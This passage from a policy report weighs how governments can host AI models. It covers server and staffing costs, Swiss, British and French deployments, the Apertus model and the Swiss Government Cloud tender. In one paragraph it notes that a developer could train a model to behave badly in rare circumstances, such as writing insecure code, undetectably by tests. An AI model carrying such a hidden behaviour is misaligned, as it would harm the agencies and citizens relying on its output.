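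The two servers could barely reach even the lower figure. If each can process 10,000 tokens a second when many people use it at once, together they can handle about 12 billion tokens during a month's office hours. They would have to run at almost full capacity, with no reserve.

Twenty-five programmers could make up the missing volume if each used the 400 million tokens a month assumed earlier for a heavy user, and their coding assistants could also run at night. But the agency would break even only by giving the open-weight model to the staff who would lose the most from using a weaker one.

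Engineers are the largest cost. If a server cost $600,000 instead of $400,000, the break-even point against the US model would rise only from 11.6 to 13.9 billion tokens. Sharing a platform among agencies helps much more, because three engineers can look after servers for many agencies. About a dozen agencies of this size, sharing four servers and one chat page, would together reach the break-even point. That is a good reason for a state to run one platform for many offices, although the European host would still be cheaper because it spreads its costs over more customers.

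An agency that may not send tax letters to any outside company can either run its own model or have clerks read everything. At $50 an hour, the 100 hours of extra reading a day would cost $105,000 a month, so even spending $73,000 on its own servers would be cheaper. The letters alone would need much less hardware, since one of these servers could process a month's letters and summaries, about 21 million tokens, in little more than half an hour. The agency saves money only if clerks stop reading the letters in full, which brings back the risk that they miss a taxpayer's illness.

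### Systems already in use

The Swiss parliament introduced an assistant called PIA ("Parlamenti Intelligentia Artificialis") in its autumn session of 2026. The 246 members of parliament, the staff of the parliamentary groups and the Parliamentary Services can use it, mainly to work through long committee papers. PIA runs on the Swiss AI Assistant from Swisscom, a telecom company majority-owned by the Swiss state. Users choose among several open-weight models. Swisscom processes and stores the data only in Switzerland and does not use it to train models.

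These details come from Netzwoche's *Wie die Parlamentsdienste KI sicher nutzbar machen* (2026), a success story that Swisscom placed in the magazine. It does not identify the models, the price or how many of those entitled to use the tool do so. PIA is still a pilot, so it shows that the arrangement is feasible, but not yet that politicians prefer it to a commercial chatbot. The Chancellery's ban on confidential text in AI tools does not apply because it binds the federal administration, not parliament.

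Britain's Department for Business and Trade uses open models for research on large collections of text, such as trade agreement articles or consultation responses. Lambert (2025), in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, reports a successful first trial with 15 users. She lists cost among the biggest challenges but gives no figure. The department shares the hardware among several teams and tests whether larger models will run on smaller machines.

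The department calls this self-hosting, but the models run on Amazon's SageMaker service, in a private network cut off from the public internet. The department therefore controls the logs and the model versions, and no AI developer sees the text. One of the department's reasons for the project was to protect sensitive trade negotiations. Because the servers belong to an American company, the arrangement protects the negotiations better against leaks than against a US order.

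France runs a shared AI service, Albert, for many ministries. Its state digital agency, DINUM, began testing Albert in 2024 to help advisers in local offices that assist people with paperwork. Other agencies can now connect their own software to Albert and use open-weight models that DINUM provides. This resembles the shared platform in the cost comparison, and it spares each ministry from hiring its own specialists. In November 2025 France and Germany also announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to develop AI for public administration. According to Lu and colleagues, it will run entirely in European data centres under a board of European nationals.

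### Apertus

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released the large language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The project began because researchers wanted to see whether Switzerland's new publicly funded supercomputer, Alps, which had about 11,000 suitable chips, could train such a model. They also wanted to show that developers can respect data owners and still produce a useful model.

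Training the larger version of Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens took 4,096 chips and about 6 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by the costs that DeepSeek and others have published, this would cost about $12 million. Failed runs and experiments usually multiply the computing needed by between 1.2 and 4, so the total before salaries may be $14 million to $48 million. DeepSeek's V3 has almost ten times as many parameters but needed less than half as many chip-hours. It uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, while Apertus uses all of them.

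The developers of Apertus used only public datasets collected from the web. They removed material from websites whose owners object to AI training, even from copies made before the owners objected, and filtered out personal details. Around 40% of the text is in languages other than English, and the model covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. The developers published the data sources and the code for preparing them, so outsiders can check what went in. This is why Apertus came first in Blankvoort and colleagues' assessment of training-data summaries. Lu and colleagues report that defining and applying these data rules took a lot of time.

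In the developers' own tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus averaged between 67 and 68%, level with Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size and about two points below a similar model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers say that Apertus also led on many languages. They therefore largely achieved their aim of showing that careful data collection need not make a model much less capable. But both comparison models were about a year old when Apertus appeared, and the tests measured the base model, not how well the finished assistant follows an official's instructions.

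Apertus is easy to host, since the larger version fits on a single high-end AI chip when stored at one byte per parameter. Apertus would suit the tax office well if its summaries of a sample of real letters proved good enough. It is less suitable for long files because it can take in only about 65,000 tokens at once, roughly 130 pages, and many committee dossiers are longer.

Apertus will also become outdated unless its makers keep training successors. Singapore changed its approach for this reason. Its SEA-LION team trained its first small models from scratch, partly because the licence of the best open model at the time barred commercial use. Once better licences were available, it switched to further training existing open models on Southeast Asian languages. For the fourth version it reduced the size from 70 billion to 27 billion parameters, because users in the region could not afford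 to run the larger one.

### The Swiss Government Cloud

Many federal AI systems will probably run on the Swiss Government Cloud. The federal IT office opened the tender on 20 October 2026, as the Bundesrat's *Swiss Government Cloud* (2026) announced. It has three parts:

- public cloud services from global companies, with two winners and up to 2 billion francs
- public cloud services that store and process data only in Switzerland and use open-source software, with two winners and up to 2 billion francs
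- a private cloud in the government's own data centres for the most sensitive applications, with one winner and up to 3 billion francs

The contracts run for 14 years, and the government will reopen the market after seven. It pays only for what it uses, so the 7 billion francs are a ceiling. Cantons and communes may use the cloud too. The government plans to choose the winners in late summer 2027.

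The tender immediately drew complaints from industry representatives and politicians that it favours foreign technology companies, some of which already supply the existing infrastructure, according to Bilanz's *Die Swiss Government Cloud löst sich in Luft auf* (2026). The digital-rights group Digitale Gesellschaft objects to high revenue thresholds and the lack of a consistent duty to use open-source software in *Daten und Geld des Bundes drohen wieder an die US-Hyperscaler zu gehen* (2026). Waldvogel (2026), summarising the group's analysis, adds that bidders in two categories need revenue of more than 500 million and may not form consortia. He concludes that probably only US providers can apply.

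That conclusion goes too far, because Swisscom and Deutsche Telekom easily exceed the threshold. Small Swiss hosts do not, and they cannot bid together because consortia are banned. The government's 2021 cloud tender also supports the critics. All five contracts went to foreign companies (Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Alibaba), partly because bidders needed data centres on at least three continents, according to Netzwoche's *Bund schreibt Cloud-Aufträge für bis zu 7 Milliarden Franken aus* (2026). Parliament responded in 2024 by asking the government to prefer open standards, open-source software and Swiss companies where possible.

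No company can win more than one contract, which the government says reduces dependence on single providers and legal systems. The rule does spread the work across companies, but all five winners could still be American. The second part of the tender requires data to be processed in Switzerland, but the announcement does not mention Swiss ownership, so a US company with a data centre in Zurich might win it and remain subject to the CLOUD Act. The critics' best point is that open source is not a criterion for the private cloud. According to Waldvogel, it is a criterion in only one part of the tender, which covers something else. A foreign supplier could therefore stop updating the software under the government's most sensitive applications, even though the servers are in federal buildings.

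The European Commission has shown that a buyer can score this kind of dependence. In April 2026 it awarded cloud contracts worth €180 million to four European providers after rating the bids on eight measures of sovereignty. VSHN's *EUR 180 Million for Sovereign Cloud*, a blog post from a Swiss company that runs cloud systems for customers, reports that one consortium scored lower because it involved a hyperscaler.

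An opinion piece, Netzwoche's *Abschottung führt auf den digitalen Holzweg* (2026), notes that EU plans to keep foreign cloud companies out of sensitive public contracts would also exclude Swiss ones. It argues that a provider's origin is a poor guide to data security, and it prefers the Swiss tender's approach. The argument holds for protection against hackers, which depends on how well a provider does its job, but not for orders from foreign authorities, because the provider's home country largely determines which authorities can give them.

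### Where a weaker model is good enough

The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading American ones. An agency that runs one on its own server sends no data to China, unlike an agency that uses the developer's own app. Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in 2025 over its handling of personal data.

The model itself can still be a problem. Chinese models may follow the official line on subjects such as Taiwan, which matters more to a foreign ministry than to a tax office. A developer could also train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances, for example by writing insecure code, and no test reliably rules this out. American models carry the same risk, but a government may trust one country's developers more than another's. It can use open-weight models from Mistral or OpenAI instead, though these are usually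 less capable.

A gap of some months between open-weight and proprietary models hardly matters for summaries, translations, simple letters and searches in an agency's own documents. The best models of early 2026 could already do this work, and an official can check the result against the original. Testing an open-weight model on a few hundred of the agency's own letters would show better than a ranking whether it is good enough.

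The gap matters more when a model works alone for hours, as a coding assistant does, because a small mistake early on can spoil everything after it. It matters most in cybersecurity, where attackers may have a newer model. For this work, depending partly on an American provider may be safer than using an older model independently.

The gap can matter even for simple tasks, because some staff will go back to a personal ChatGPT account if they find the official assistant clumsy, as interviewees told Mikalef and colleagues. The agency will then have paid for servers without protecting the text those staff enter. Lu and colleagues therefore advise governments to ask whether people will choose the official tool before paying for it. A strong open-weight model with a good chat page may protect data better than a fully documented one that staff avoid.

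A government that hosts its own model must also update the software, control who can reach it and watch for break-ins, work that a cloud company would otherwise do. Security researchers have found more than a thousand servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, open to anyone on the internet. A small commune that made this mistake could expose its citizens' letters. Unless it has experienced administrators, it should use a domestic host or a platform run by its canton.

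The chips remain foreign in every arrangement. Nearly all of the suitable ones are American designs, and most are made in Taiwan. Companies in France, Japan and the United Arab Emirates are developing their own, but Meinhardt and colleagues describe this as a long and uncertain process for countries without a history of making chips. US export controls considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. But unlike an order to a chatbot provider, an export ban would not stop servers that are already running. The agency could keep using them for years, and the ban would affect it only when it needed to replace or expand them.
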